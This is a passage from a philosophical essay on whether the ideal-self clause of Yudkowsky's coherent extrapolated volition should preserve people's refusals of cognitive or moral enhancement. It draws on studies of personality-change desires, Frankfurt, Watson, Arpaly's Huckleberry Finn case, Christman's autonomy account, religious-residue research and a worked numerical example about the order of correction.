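The opposing argument assumes that refusers, like most people, wish to be better than they are. Psychologists have good evidence that most people want to be different. Reynolds (2020), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes a 2016 study in which 78% of people wanted more of at least one of the "Big Five" personality traits, which are extraversion, emotional stability, conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness to experience. Among young adults across many countries, an average of 60% currently want to change their personality, according to Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*

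People do not seem to want virtue most, though. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* cites research in which participants who could pick only three goals preferred becoming more sociable to becoming more assertive, and becoming more productive to becoming more responsible. In Sun and Goodwin's *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), 800 people rated their own traits and how much they wanted to change each one, and 958 people who knew them well did the same on their behalf. Both groups wanted less change in morally relevant traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. This held even after the researchers controlled for how much of each trait people already had.

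Sun and Goodwin's result suggests that the yearning to be better is weaker than Yudkowsky hoped, but it doesn't refute his guess that most people have it. Leach and Iyer (2023) review research on moral self-improvement and explain that people's desires to stay consistent and think well of themselves can overpower their wish to improve. The same desires could lie behind some refusals of enhancement. A woman who says "that isn't who I am" may be stating an ideal or only protecting a flattering picture of herself.

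Sun, Wilt, Meindl and colleagues (2023) later asked 1,818 participants to describe, in their own words, one change that would make them more moral, and then report their motives. PsyPost's *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* (2023) reports that participants were more motivated to make changes that would benefit themselves than ones that would benefit others. Ruth is already attempting her change every evening, and the researchers warned that they had asked about changes people felt motivated to make, not ones they were already attempting.

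Gander and Wagner ran a newer and larger test, asking about 24 "character strengths", a standard list of valued traits that includes kindness, perseverance and gratitude. Their first study had 2,792 German-speaking adults who had signed up for an online programme to raise their well-being, and their second had 6,787 English-speaking adults. On average, people wanted more of all 24 strengths. How closely a strength was associated with well-being predicted how much people wanted to change it, but how moral it was did not. They therefore did not reproduce the special reluctance to change moral traits, or find any special eagerness to change them.

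People in their studies mostly wanted to gain the strengths they lacked, but in the first study those who were already more spiritual tended to want more spirituality. This supports the premise that devout people aspire to be more devout. It gives less support to the conclusion that religious refusers' ideals lead to enhancement, because a woman who grows in a faith that teaches plain living would presumably grow more attached to plain living.

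None of these studies covered technical means. In four studies reported in *Preferences for psychological enhancements* (2008), Riis, Simmons and Goodwin asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to enhance their social, emotional and cognitive traits. People were much more reluctant to enhance traits they thought fundamental to who they are, such as ease in company, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) gives the full ranking, from reflexes and rote memory at the bottom to empathy and kindness at the top. Most people would find Ruth's first refusal puzzling, because rote memory is among the traits they care least about keeping as they are. But she considers her plainness fundamental, and the researchers did not ask about that.

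The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, took the main result to mean that the more people identify with a trait, the less they want to improve it. Philosophy, et cetera's *Wanting to Improve (but not artificially)* (2009) replied that people can refuse a pill and still want to improve. For each trait in the first study, people could say that they would take a pill to get better at it, that they wished they were better but would not take a pill, or that they did not wish to be better. According to Philosophy, et cetera, only 25% of the reluctance came from people who did not wish to be better. Fear of changing who they fundamentally were explained 40% of it, and this fear rose almost exactly in step with how fundamental a trait seemed. Most of the reluctance, then, came from people who wanted to be better but objected to the means, which is Ruth's position on patience.

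When Riis and colleagues showed people advertising lines that presented a drug as enabling their fundamental self instead of enhancing it, interest in enhancing more fundamental traits rose and the preference for enhancing less fundamental ones disappeared. An enthusiast could conclude that such refusals are shallow, since only the slogan changed. A commenter on Hanson's post thought the result showed that people's idea of their self is fragile and shifts with the social situation.

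But the two slogans make different claims, and one of them may be false. If Ruth is gentle whenever she has slept, a device that let her be gentle when tired would arguably enable a self she already has, and she might accept it under that description. If she has never been gentle, the slogan about enabling would mislead her. A machine extrapolating her wish should use whichever description is true. The participants were also answering questions about hypothetical drugs and had not spent years living by a refusal. People who have may be harder to sway with a slogan.

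### When the ideal includes the route

Refusers can reply that a person may care how she becomes patient as well as whether she does. Ruth wants to grow patient by practice, or to receive patience from God, and does not want somebody to install it. Armstrong's proposal allows for such wishes, because it counts preferences about how one achieves something among the preferences about who one is. Some accounts of autonomy allow for them too, including one that Schaefer and colleagues mention, by the philosopher John Christman. He holds that a person's desires are autonomous only if she assents to the process that produced them. Ruth does not assent to the device, so on his account the patience it produced would not be fully her own. A machine could predict that she would assent afterwards, but the device would already have shaped her by then.

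The reply needs testing on a case where the result is identical. In one future, Ruth tries to answer her father gently, often fails, apologises, and after many years notices that repeated questions no longer bother her. In the other, the clinic fits the device and she is just as gentle a day later. Suppose that at sixty she acts and feels the same towards everybody in both futures. If Ruth only wants to be gentle, she has no reason at sixty to prefer either life, and the device was better for her father. If she wants to have become gentle by practice, the two lives differ in something she cares about, even though nobody could tell them apart by watching her at sixty. That wish is coherent. A pilgrim who walks to a shrine reaches the same altar as a tourist who takes the train, but the walk itself matters to the pilgrim.

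People also judge others morally by more than results. In the four studies of *When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak*, adults and children compared people who had all done the right thing. Adults thought better of someone who had first overcome a conflicting desire, while children aged three to eight thought better of someone who had felt no such desire. The adults' answer fits Ruth's sense that effort matters. But it also raises a problem for her, because once she has become patient, by whatever route, she no longer has much to overcome. If she values the struggle itself, her ideal self would have to go on struggling, and she could not wish to be free of her temper.

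Someone might object that the routes are not different, since they may do the same thing to the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* notes that meditation and prayer can have the same physiological effects as drugs. A person who prays only to calm down has no good answer and might as well take the drug. Ruth can answer the objection because she prays to speak to God, and the calm is a side effect.

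The reply is harder to state if Ruth is waiting for grace than if she hopes to become patient through practice. Patience that God gives is also unearned, so she cannot complain that the device would make her patient without effort. Her objection has to be about the giver, or about asking and waiting. It also depends on whether God gives such things, which the machine would have to consider under "knew more", and on whether God might give them through a clinic, as the Mormon transhumanists would expect.

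The reply therefore succeeds for some refusers and not for others. One sign of whether it succeeds for Ruth is how she would react if practice failed. If she was as short-tempered as ever after thirty years and then called the clinic without regret, her ideal was patience, and practice was only her preferred means. If she still thought it better to have tried, practice was part of her ideal. A machine can also look at the help she already accepts. She presumably doesn't mind being calmer after a good night's sleep or a cup of tea, so she needs at least a rough reason, beyond its being new, for treating the device differently.

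How the machine models Ruth also matters. Yudkowsky has it predict a better Fred by reducing his hatred directly, which is roughly what the clinic offers. But he also describes letting a modelled person grow up for another fifty years. After practising for those years, the modelled Ruth would know whether the practice was worth it, and could recommend it or warn against it from experience.

The reply is weakest when the refuser's choice of route harms someone else. Ruth's forgetfulness causes her neighbours a moment's awkwardness, and they can tell her their names again. But she loses her temper with an old man who may have three years left, and learning patience through practice could take ten. The woman she wishes to be loves him, and might decide that earning her patience while he endured her temper was a kind of vanity.

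## The case that second-order desires lack the authority to settle it

Ruth and the people who want her to accept the implant disagree about what her ideal includes, but both sides assume that her ideal should settle the question. Some philosophers doubt that it should. Ruth's wish not to want a better memory is itself a desire, and being about another desire does not make it wiser or more truly hers. It may even be less trustworthy than her desire for a better memory, because people take many of their ideals from parents, preachers and neighbours before they are old enough to question them.

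### Where the hierarchy stops

Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) raised the classic objection to Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires. Frankfurt held that a desire is more truly a person's own when she has a second-order volition in its favour. Watson asks why she should care about her second-order volitions. Frankfurt's wanton doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act, and a person could be just as indifferent about which of her second-order desires wins. Second-order desires are still desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders".

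Suppose Ruth sometimes finds her scruples tiresome and wishes she were more easygoing and did not fret over what she ought to want. This wish is about her second-order desire, so it is a third-order desire. If higher-order desires have more authority, this one counts in favour of the implant, and a fourth-order desire could reverse the result again.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He replied that a person can identify "decisively" with a first-order desire, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question to ask. Watson objects that if being decisive only means refusing to go to a higher order, the stopping point is arbitrary. He adds that if it means something more, the authority comes from the commitment and the orders do not matter, since a person can commit herself directly to a course of action without any desires about her desires.

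Frankfurt later compared this to checking a sum. After a few checks a person is confident of the total and can reasonably stop, because she expects every further check to agree. This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, and it is a good description of Ruth if she has thought hard about the implant and keeps reaching the same conclusion. But someone who learned at school that seven eights are fifty-four will get the same wrong total however often she checks.

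Watson's own proposal is to separate wanting from valuing. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would set out, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He thinks people usually first ask what is worth doing, and that their wishes about their own desires follow from the answer. On this account, Ruth starts from the judgement that a plain life is a good one. That judgement supports her refusal better than a desire's place in a hierarchy does, but other people can dispute it, because judgements about what is good can be mistaken. Watson later acknowledged that people can freely do things they do not think best, simply because they are fun. Ruth's pleasure at the thought of remembering everything may therefore be as much her own as her disapproval of it.

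### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

A machine might still use second-order wishes to break ties, if they were usually the better guide. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) discusses a case in which they are the worse guide. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is a white boy travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from the woman who owns him. He decides to do what he thinks is right and sets off in a canoe to report Jim, but when two slave hunters ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he can't bring himself to tell the truth and says the man is white. Afterwards he despises himself for lacking "the spunk of a rabbit".

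Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement akrasia. Arpaly calls Huck's case inverse akrasia, because he does right by acting against his judgement. She thinks he deserves praise, on at least one reading of the story, whereas the philosopher Jonathan Bennett had read him as merely soft-hearted. While they travel, Huck keeps noticing things that show Jim to be a person like himself, and his reluctance is a response to that fact, although he never puts it into words. He is the opposite of people who hold liberal opinions but cross the road when a stranger of another race approaches. Arpaly also describes a student who preaches the selfishness he has read about in Ayn Rand's novels but loses sleep helping his classmates.

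The ideal-self clause gives a bad result for Huck. He wishes he were a boy with the nerve to do his duty, so a machine that predicted what he would do if he were closer to his ideal would have him tell the slave hunters the truth. Giving priority to the ideal looked harmless in Yudkowsky's example because Fred's ideal was decent and his desire was murderous. Huck's conscience is the dangerous part of him, but it has the same place in his psychology as Fred's rule against hatred has in Fred's. Knowing more might save Jim, if it made Huck see clearly what he has half noticed, but the ideal-self clause would still favor turning Jim in.

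Huck never corrects his ideal. When the question returns later in the novel, he decides to help Jim and says, "All right, then, I'll GO to hell". Oxford University Press' *Being true to your true self* (2015) describes him as rejecting his upbringing, his conscience and, as he supposes, eternal happiness.

It does not follow that a machine should trust impulses instead. In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) objects that Arpaly and Bennett neglect the end of the book, where Huck helps Tom Sawyer turn Jim's captivity into a game. The boys hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth, and fill his cabin with rats, and Huck shows no concern. Even on the raft, when Jim talks of freeing his children, Huck feels sorry for the man who owns them. Clarke argues that a slave-owning society has shaped Huck's sympathies as well as his principles, so the sympathies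 cannot reliably correct the principles. He thinks that people need conscious moral deliberation to overcome wrongful assumptions, and Huck gave that up after meeting the slave hunters, when he resolved to do whatever came "handiest".

*Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024) disputes the example on different grounds. It treats the inverse akrasia as merely alleged and makes a case for moral incapacity, which is closer to the situation of the mother who cannot bring herself to abandon her child.

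Arpaly's argument doesn't depend on who is right about Twain. It requires only that a person's feelings can be better than his principles, and people like the kind student are common enough. But Clarke's reading does count against reversing the clause and always siding with the feeling. Ruth's wish for a better memory, for example, might come from noticing how much it hurt the widow when Ruth forgot her name, or it might come from vanity.

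### The rest of the person

Arpaly's work with Timothy Schroeder suggests how a machine could weigh a feeling against a principle without always favoring one over the other. In *Praise, blame and the whole self* (1999), they argue that praise and blame depend on how well the motives behind an act are integrated into the agent's whole personality. They reject the idea of a "Real Self" made up of reflective reason or higher-order volitions. On their view, Huck is a good boy because his friendship with Jim is more fully integrated into his personality than his opinions about property are.

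On this approach, a machine would look at how much of Ruth's life fits her refusal. Her plainness may show in how she dresses, what she laughs at, whom she visits and what she regrets. If so, much of her character supports the refusal, even if she explains it badly. A woman who joined the church three weeks ago and repeats its slogans might be just as sincere, yet have much less in her character to support what she says. Most people have no worked-out theory of who they wish to be, so a machine that relied on stated ideals would favour those who talk well about themselves.

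The philosopher Chandra Sripada gives a more detailed account of what lies behind an ideal, which Rudy-Hiller summarises and then criticises in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*. For Sripada, a person's deep self consists of what she cares about. Someone who cares about a thing desires it for its own sake, works to keep up her motivation when it fades, tends to judge the thing good, and feels joy or distress as it does well or badly. A person can be wrong about whether she cares. Sripada imagines a man with a puritanical upbringing who judges that he must avoid all pleasures of the flesh, although he does not care about sexual propriety. Sripada adds that the man might care about pleasing his family and church, which could explain his reactions. The same might be true of Ruth. If she cares about her church and not about plainness, her refusal still expresses something deep in her, but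 it would lapse if the church changed its position.

These theories were built to settle who deserves praise and blame, so they don't directly answer the question about the clause. In *Responsibility, Applied Ethics, and Complex Autonomy Theories*, Arpaly makes a similar point, that philosophers too readily assume that accounts of identification have consequences for responsibility or applied ethics. A teacher who reads a novel when she means to prepare her class may not identify with what she is doing, but she is still to blame. Rudy-Hiller similarly imagines a Huck who masters his reluctance and hands Jim over. This Huck acts against his deepest cares, and he is still blameworthy. So whether a theory follows Frankfurt's hierarchy or one of its rivals, its account of what is most truly a person's own does not settle what she answers for. It would take a further argument to show that it settles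 what a machine should do on her behalf.

### Ideals that other people put there

John Christman looks at the history of a desire instead of its place in a person's psychology. His requirement of assent is that she did not resist the process that produced the desire, or would not have resisted it had she paid attention to it, and that her reflection is free of self-deception. He accepts that a person can autonomously form any desire, however evil or slavish.

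Suppose Leah grew up in a much stricter church than Ruth's. She sincerely believes that a good woman does not know more than her husband, so she refuses the implant and is ashamed of enjoying arithmetic. She doesn't know that the teaching is only sixty years old, or that the elders introduced it after two women out-argued them at a meeting. Her ideal fails Christman's requirement if she would be furious to learn this, but it may pass if she would be untroubled because she thinks God uses foolish men too.

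Leah is invented, but Amish people deciding as adults whether to be baptised face something like Christman's question. The test is imperfect, because the upbringing that gave a young woman the ideal also formed the judgement she uses to assess it. A girl who has learned that grateful daughters never question their teachers will probably approve of how she was taught. But outsiders can't discount her approval on that ground alone, because a liberal upbringing that prizes independence also shapes how a woman later judges that upbringing, and few people think this alone makes her love of independence a sham.

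Stigma can instead impose an ideal that favours alteration. Watson describes a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the devil's work and sees no reason at all to act on them, and contrasts him with a celibate who sees some value in sex but gives it up for a life he thinks better. Suppose the first man is attracted to other men and wishes he were someone who was not. Every step of the preservation argument that protected Ruth also applies to him. His ideal excludes the desire, so an improved version of him would feel it less, and a machine would conclude that his extrapolated wish is to be rid of it. If a clinic offered a device that made gay people straight, the clause would favour fitting it.

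Many people in Ruth's position would be appalled by that result, and so would many who think her refusal is the product of indoctrination. Both groups need a reason that applies to her case as well as the man's. It is not enough to say that society gave the man his ideal, because society also gave Ruth hers and gave most people their belief in kindness. Watson offers part of an answer. He points out that acculturation can leave a person with a lasting aversion, to divorce for instance, that she sees no justification for. She feels guilty, and may even say that divorce is wicked, but she does not value staying married. Rudy-Hiller similarly distinguishes accepting a norm from being in its grip, and gives the example of someone who has kept kosher since childhood and realises one day that the rules mean nothing to her.

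Disabled people's wishes are harder to sort. Some of the activists in Hahn and Belt's survey who wanted a cure may have wanted to escape stigma, but pain and exhaustion are also reasons to want one. A woman in constant pain would presumably still want to be rid of it after learning all about stigma. A man who wants longer legs because people laugh at him in the street might lose that wish, though he could also say that he has one life, the laughing won't stop in time for him, and he would like the legs anyway.

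### An avenger's ideal

Anton's brother was killed in a feud, and Anton believes a man who forgives such a thing is worthless. Lately he has caught himself pitying the killer, who has small children, and he despises himself for it. A clinic offers him a device that would ease his hatred. He refuses because he does not want to be someone who lets his brother's death go.

Anton is as wholehearted as Ruth, and the preservation argument applies equally to him. The man he wishes to be refuses the device and feels no pity, so a machine that moved him closer to that ideal would give his pity less weight. Fred's hatred was overridden because Fred believed that hatred is never a reason to kill, but Anton has no such belief about pity.

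Requiring Anton's desires to be consistent would not exclude his ideal. *The Desire Machine*, a philosophical paper about when it is rational to change one's desires, considers the proposal that a person's desires need only cohere, so that the person does not, for example, want something while wanting not to want it. It objects that Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia would then count as appropriate, given the rest of what he wanted. Christman's requirement does not exclude Anton's ideal either, if he knows exactly how his father taught him about honour and is grateful for it.

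The paper's own solution is to judge desires by whether they are fitting. Fear is fitting when its object could do harm, and a desire is fitting when its object is worth desiring. This can vary between creatures, since it is fitting for a dog to want dog food. Anton's vengeance could fail this standard, but the paper concedes that adopting it means giving up pure subjectivism, the view that only a person's own attitudes determine what is good for her. A machine using the standard would have to get its idea of what is desirable from somewhere other than Anton. The standard could then also be used against Ruth, because someone who thinks forgetfulness undesirable would call her ideal unfitting.

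Yudkowsky considered building compassion into the procedure and leaving hatred out. He asks anyone who proposes this, "whence came your decision that compassion was positive, and hate wasn't?" Because that judgement came from a human mind, he wants the machine to extrapolate people's capacity to make such judgements, as part of their wish to be better, instead of using a programmer's list of approved emotions. He gives the same answer to someone who fears that other people are rotten. The idea of something nicer that makes them look rotten is also in a human mind, and the machine can find it there.

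The answer works well against programmers who would write their own virtues into the machine. It may also be enough for humanity as a whole, since plenty of people do judge compassion better than hatred. It does much less for a single person. If nothing in Anton prefers compassion, extrapolating Anton will not produce the preference. He does pity the killer, and extrapolation could build on that, but under the clause as written the pity is a weakness that he wishes away. More knowledge might change him, perhaps if he learned that the killer had acted in terror, and so might growing up farther among other people, but it is hard to see why either must. Yudkowsky also allowed for a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could switch the machine off but not adjust it. That safeguard would be far too blunt here, because switching the machine off over Anton would also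 end whatever protection it gave Ruth.

A better response is to separate what Anton wishes from what anyone should help him do. Yudkowsky says he would not kill Steve whatever Fred's volition turned out to be, and that he would decline to help with some things even if people's extrapolated wishes agreed on them. He thinks a machine running CEV could properly decline as well, though he calls this one person's opinion. The limit also need not come from a programmer's taste, because the killer has his own wish to stay alive. On this view, a machine could respect Anton's refusal of the device, since his hatred harms nobody until he acts on it, and still give him no help with the revenge. The same limit hardly affects Ruth's refusal of a better memory, but it does bear on her refusal of patience, because her father suffers from her temper.

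### A clause that these critics could accept

One repair would be to extend the clause to read "were more the people we wished we were, so far as we would still wish it after learning how we came to". This condition would apply equally to ideals that favour alteration and ideals that oppose it. It keeps Christman's concern with how a person came to hold an ideal, and it does not depend on whether an outsider approves of the ideal. A machine would have to predict people's considered reactions rather than their initial shock, since Leah might tear up her prayer book on the day she heard about the elders and want it back a month later. It would also have to predict how she would react if she could drop the ideal without losing her family, because otherwise it would mistake her fear for conviction.

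The condition doesn't completely escape the regress, because Leah would judge the history of her ideal by her other values, which have histories too. Watson thinks this is unavoidable, since a person can reject some of her principles only from the standpoint of others that she keeps. But he doesn't draw a sceptical conclusion from it. If Leah examines each of her values against the rest and finds no reason to object to any of them, she has done about as much as anyone can.

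Arpaly would have grounds to want something more, because Huck would pass the test. If told that he learned his principles in Sunday school, he would probably reply that a boy ought to learn them there. He already blames his upbringing for his failure to report Jim, since he thinks nobody started him right when he was little. The machine would also have to show him that his reluctance was a response to everything he had noticed about Jim, and check whether he would still want to be rid of it. Clarke could welcome this, since it replaces blind trust in feeling with deliberation. Ruth would have to face the widow's hurt as squarely as she faces the danger of pride.

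Ruth would probably pass, because she knows where her ideal comes from, chose it as an adult, and has felt the pull of the clinic and thought about it. Most Amish adults who made an informed choice to join would pass for similar reasons, though some would discover that they hold their ideal only because they fear losing their families. Many Deaf people and people with dwarfism who are proud of who they are would also pass. They may have formed their pride in response to contempt, but few would be embarrassed to learn that. Watson's celibate passes. The man who blames the devil for his desires probably fails if he comes to see that his ideal rests only on other people's disgust. If it rests on theology, the outcome depends on whether he would keep the theology. Anton may well pass, in which case only the limit on harming others would restrain him.

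Failing the test would not mean that a person wants the enhancement. If Leah gives up her ideal when she learns about the elders, this shows only that she no longer refuses for that reason. She might take up arithmetic and still not want a device in her head.

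## Whether the answer depends on what is corrected first

Under the repaired clause, Leah learns how she came by her ideal before anyone asks whether she still holds it. Yudkowsky's original wording does not specify whether knowledge or the ideal comes first, and the order could matter a great deal to someone whose ideal rests on a belief. If a machine corrects her beliefs first, her ideal may have changed by the time it asks who she wishes to be. If it moves her closer to her ideal first, it may strengthen a scruple that she would have dropped had she known more.

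### What Yudkowsky wrote about the order

Yudkowsky insisted that the evaluation cannot be circular. Nobody can ask what definition of "flongy" a person would choose if she were flongier, because the question already uses the word it is meant to define. But the evaluation can go in rounds. For example, a better-informed Ruth would choose a definition of wisdom, and her wiser selves would revise it. He thought the rounds could reach a steady state, in which asking again no longer changes the answer.

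Knowledge comes first in that example and in Fred's case, where the machine checks his hope of hating nobody against the truth about celestial beings before relying on it. The choice of which desires to leave out also comes early, but Ruth could use it to protect a scruple from new knowledge only if she chose before learning anything. Yudkowsky does not say when she chooses.

Yudkowsky did not commit himself to a single order. Asked how billions of wishes could ever agree, he said he would not object to a procedure that tried one order of evaluation, tried a different one if the first produced no agreement, and then gave up. He wanted the search kept small so that it would not amount to gerrymandering. He did not name the two orders, so they may not be the two at issue here. The procedure would also choose between them by whether humanity's wishes agree, which has little to do with whether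 an order treats Ruth correctly. Whether her refusal is preserved could therefore depend on a choice made to reconcile other people.

He also accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different steady states, each best by its own standard. His reaction was "okay. Whatever", as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. But a woman deciding whether to have an operation would probably want to know which steady state she was in.

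### A worked example

An invented case shows when the order of correction matters. A memory implant would help Miriam keep track of the eleven medicines her sick young son takes each day. She is also curious about what such a memory would be like, though she thinks this is an idle reason. Her reasons against the implant are that she is content with the limits she was given and that she believes God has forbidden people to alter their minds. The weights are also invented, with a plus sign for reasons in favor of the implant and a minus sign for reasons against it.

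| Miriam's reason | Weight | Does she endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | +3 | No |
| Care for her sick child | +4 | Yes |
| Contentment with given limits | −5 | Yes |
| Obedience to a divine command | −4 | Yes, because she believes God gave the command |

The weights add up to −2, so Miriam refuses. Now suppose that making her more the person she wishes she were doubles the weight of every reason she endorses and halves the weight of every reason she does not.

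If the machine takes this ideal-self step first, it gets 1.5 + 8 − 10 − 8 = −8.5, the firmer refusal that the preservation argument predicts. If it then finds that God gave no such command, it removes the −8 for obedience and the total rises to −0.5, so Miriam still refuses, but only just.

If the machine corrects the belief first, it gets 3 + 4 − 5 = +2, and a machine that stopped there would fit the implant. The effect of the ideal-self step then depends on why Miriam endorses contentment. If she values it for itself, the total is 1.5 + 8 − 10 = −0.5, and she refuses again. If she endorsed it only because she thought God had set her limits, then after losing that belief she still feels content out of habit but no longer endorses the feeling. The machine halves the weight of her contentment, and the total is 1.5 + 8 − 2.5 = +7.

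| What the machine finds | Ideal first | Knowledge first |
|---|---|---|
| The belief is true | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| The belief is false, and Miriam values contentment for itself | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| The belief is false, and she valued contentment only because of it | −0.5 | +7 |

The order of correction matters only when correcting a belief changes what Miriam endorses. Otherwise the machine removes the same reason and doubles or halves the same other reasons in either order.

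Where the two orders disagree, taking the ideal first looks like a mistake. The machine doubled Miriam's contentment while she endorsed it, then removed her reason for endorsing it without reassessing the doubling. Yudkowsky's idea of evaluating in rounds would correct this. If the machine repeats the ideal-self step, curiosity falls to 0.75, care rises to 16 and contentment falls to −5, for a total of +11.75, so both orders favour the implant. If Miriam values contentment for itself, a second round gives a total of −3.25 in either order, and she refuses. After two rounds, the answer depends on why she values contentment, not on the order.

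Rounds would not help if the ideal-self step changed what Miriam was willing to learn. Her ideal might be to trust God without testing him. A machine that first made her more trusting and then let her decide which questions to investigate might never reach the correction. Yudkowsky's rule about leaving out desires does not mention facts, so she probably could not use it to avoid the correction.

The −0.5 result is also fragile. If the ideal-self step raised endorsed reasons by less than half instead of doubling them, Miriam would accept the implant even though she values contentment for itself. Much of this fragility comes from her care for her son. Without the sick child, she would refuse in every case in the table and in both orders, even after her endorsement of contentment had lapsed. Ruth's first refusal resembles that version of Miriam's case, because nothing Ruth endorses counts strongly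 in favour of accepting. Her refusal of the patience device is closer to Miriam's original case, because her love for her father favours accepting.

### If the belief is true

When knowledge confirms Miriam's belief, both orders of correction give −8.5. She might become even firmer if her −4 for obedience reflected doubt about whether the command was real. Certainty might then change it to −8, and the ideal-self step would give −16.5.

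But confirming that God exists would not settle what God wants. The machine might find that he exists but has said nothing about implants. Miriam's obedience would then drop out, but her reason for contentment would remain because God would still have given her the limits. The total would be −0.5. Or the Mormon transhumanists might be right that technology is among God's ordained means. If Miriam's obedience then counted +4 for the implant instead of −4 against it, the total would be +7.5 in either order, and the answer would have changed because of her own piety.

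People tend to expect that better knowledge will confirm what they already believe. Yudkowsky uses this in discussing what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers built a superintelligence. He imagines programmers cautious enough to fear their own errors, who ask what advice would keep even an atheistic American Jew writing such a machine from ruining the future of Islam. He would ignore an instruction to implement the Qur'an. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate a version of himself that knew more, far enough that they would expect everyone to end up "seeing the light of Islam". Yudkowsky could follow that advice while expecting a different result. He adds that if the programmers had someone preview the outcome, he would not want them to discover that "we'll all end up as atheists" and be tempted to interfere.

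So a confident believer has little reason, by her own standards, to object when the machine corrects beliefs first, because she expects to be in the top row of the table. If Miriam insisted that the machine consult her ideal first and keep it away from the evidence, it would not be quite fair to suspect her of doubting. She might be certain of God and still distrust a machine's idea of knowledge, particularly if she thinks people come to know God through prayer and worship and not through anything a machine could model.

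Yudkowsky tells believers that if some scripture really is the source of all goodness, "you're covered", because improved people would discover it. This reassures believers who are right, but it offers nothing to someone who would want to go on living by her faith even if it were false. Of the people who refuse enhancement, she may have the most to lose if knowledge is corrected first.

### Whether ideals outlast beliefs

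In Miriam's case, the answer depends on whether she would still value contentment after losing the belief that supported it. Fred's hope survives because Yudkowsky stipulates that it will, but only in part. Fred loses the part about pure energy along with the myth and keeps the wish to hate nobody. Miriam's ideal could divide in the same way. Keeping the limits God gave her makes no sense without God, but living gratefully within limits might.

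Psychologists have studied something close to this in people who have left a religion, and call the traces that remain "religious residue". The main paper, *Religious residue* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2021), compared people who are religious, people who used to be and people who never were. Its first study covered 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, and the next two covered 1,626 and 31,604. About 21% of the first sample had left a religion, according to *People who have lost their religion show "residues" of religious past* (Young, 2020). On measures such as how helpful people considered themselves, those who had left scored between the religious and the never religious in all three places.

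The second study also looked at behaviour. Participants could give part of their payment to Save the Children, and those who had left religion gave less than the religious but more than the never religious. They could also offer time for an extra survey, and the religious offered more than either of the other groups. In the third study, which used annual data from New Zealand, participants who left religion were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop.

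Young points out that participants in the first two studies answered questions about their religion first, which may have reminded religious and formerly religious people to present themselves as generous. Van Tongeren replied that this was unlikely to matter, because the researchers asked about many different things. Young also points out that many people with no religion volunteer, so being a volunteer may be a separate identity that resists change. That weakens the claim about religion, but it would help some refusers, because a person who learned to help others in church and now thinks of herself simply as someone who helps has an ideal that no longer depends on the belief.

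Helpfulness is an easy ideal to keep, since most secular people admire it too. Miriam's values are closest to tradition and conformity. *Faith still shapes morals and values*, an article in The Conversation by some of the residue researchers, describes a study that followed young Americans for 10 to 11 years, from adolescence into their twenties. Those who stayed religious supported security, conformity and tradition most, followed by those who had left religion and then those who had never been religious. The effect was strongest among former evangelical Protestants.

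Other values moved in the opposite direction. Gayman (2021), in *‘Residue effect’*, reports that young people who had left religion were more likely than the never religious to endorse self-direction, pleasure and achievement. The researchers speculated that some religious settings had restricted these freedoms. A woman who left Miriam's church might therefore keep some of her respect for given limits but also become more ambitious, and her ambition would count in favor of the implant.

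The researchers found a similar pattern in moral attitudes. *Religious Identity and Morality* reports three studies, of 312, 957 and 2,071 people, on five "moral foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the first study, religious people endorsed these foundations most, people who had never been religious endorsed them least, and people who had left religion fell in between. The second study replicated this. Purity includes disgust at certain acts, and some unease about altering the body may be a form of that disgust.

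But the residue may wear off. The Conversation also reports that the longer people have been out of religion, the more their values resemble those of people who were never religious. An ideal that outlasts the belief by ten years would survive a short extrapolation, but perhaps not one that lets Miriam grow up for another fifty years. Fred's hope, by contrast, was supposed to grow stronger.

Some convictions leave no residue when people give them up. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025), by members of the same group, finds that people who leave religion hold more liberal views than religious people, based on eight samples totaling 11,017 people in three countries. Petrova (2025), in *Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion*, reports that leaving tended to come before the political change in a study that followed 1,857 young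 people. Petrova (2026), in *Former Christians express more progressive political views than lifelong nonbelievers*, describes a later study in which former Christians in America were more liberal than people who grew up without religion. The shift was closely linked to how threatening they found conservative Christian groups. A woman who left a church that had forbidden implants might likewise want one more than somebody who had never heard of the ban.

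All this evidence applies poorly to Miriam because it concerns people who stopped calling themselves religious, and many of them still believed. The John Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away* quotes Van Tongeren saying that people left evangelicalism "even though they may not have privately disbelieved in God". Pew Research Center (2024) found that most religiously unaffiliated Americans believe in God or another higher power. *New research shows God-believing 'nones' align closely with religious Americans* (Gayman, 2026) reports that those who believe in God are far more likely than other unaffiliated people to share the policy preferences of religious people. Former members may therefore keep their values partly because they keep their beliefs. The machine in the example would remove a belief and leave Miriam in her church, which is nearly the reverse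 of what happened to these people.

An intermediate score can also hide large differences between people. If half of those who left kept all their old values and the other half lost them, the average would be the same as if everyone had kept half, even though Miriam would have kept either all of hers or none.

Even if Miriam still endorsed her contentment after losing the belief, she would refuse only if contentment kept more than 4.75 of its original 5 points, because the ideal-self step gives 1.5 + 8 minus twice its weight. Without the sick child, it would need to keep only about 0.75. On these invented numbers, someone like Ruth would still refuse if contentment kept a small part of its weight, but Miriam would refuse only if it kept nearly all of it.

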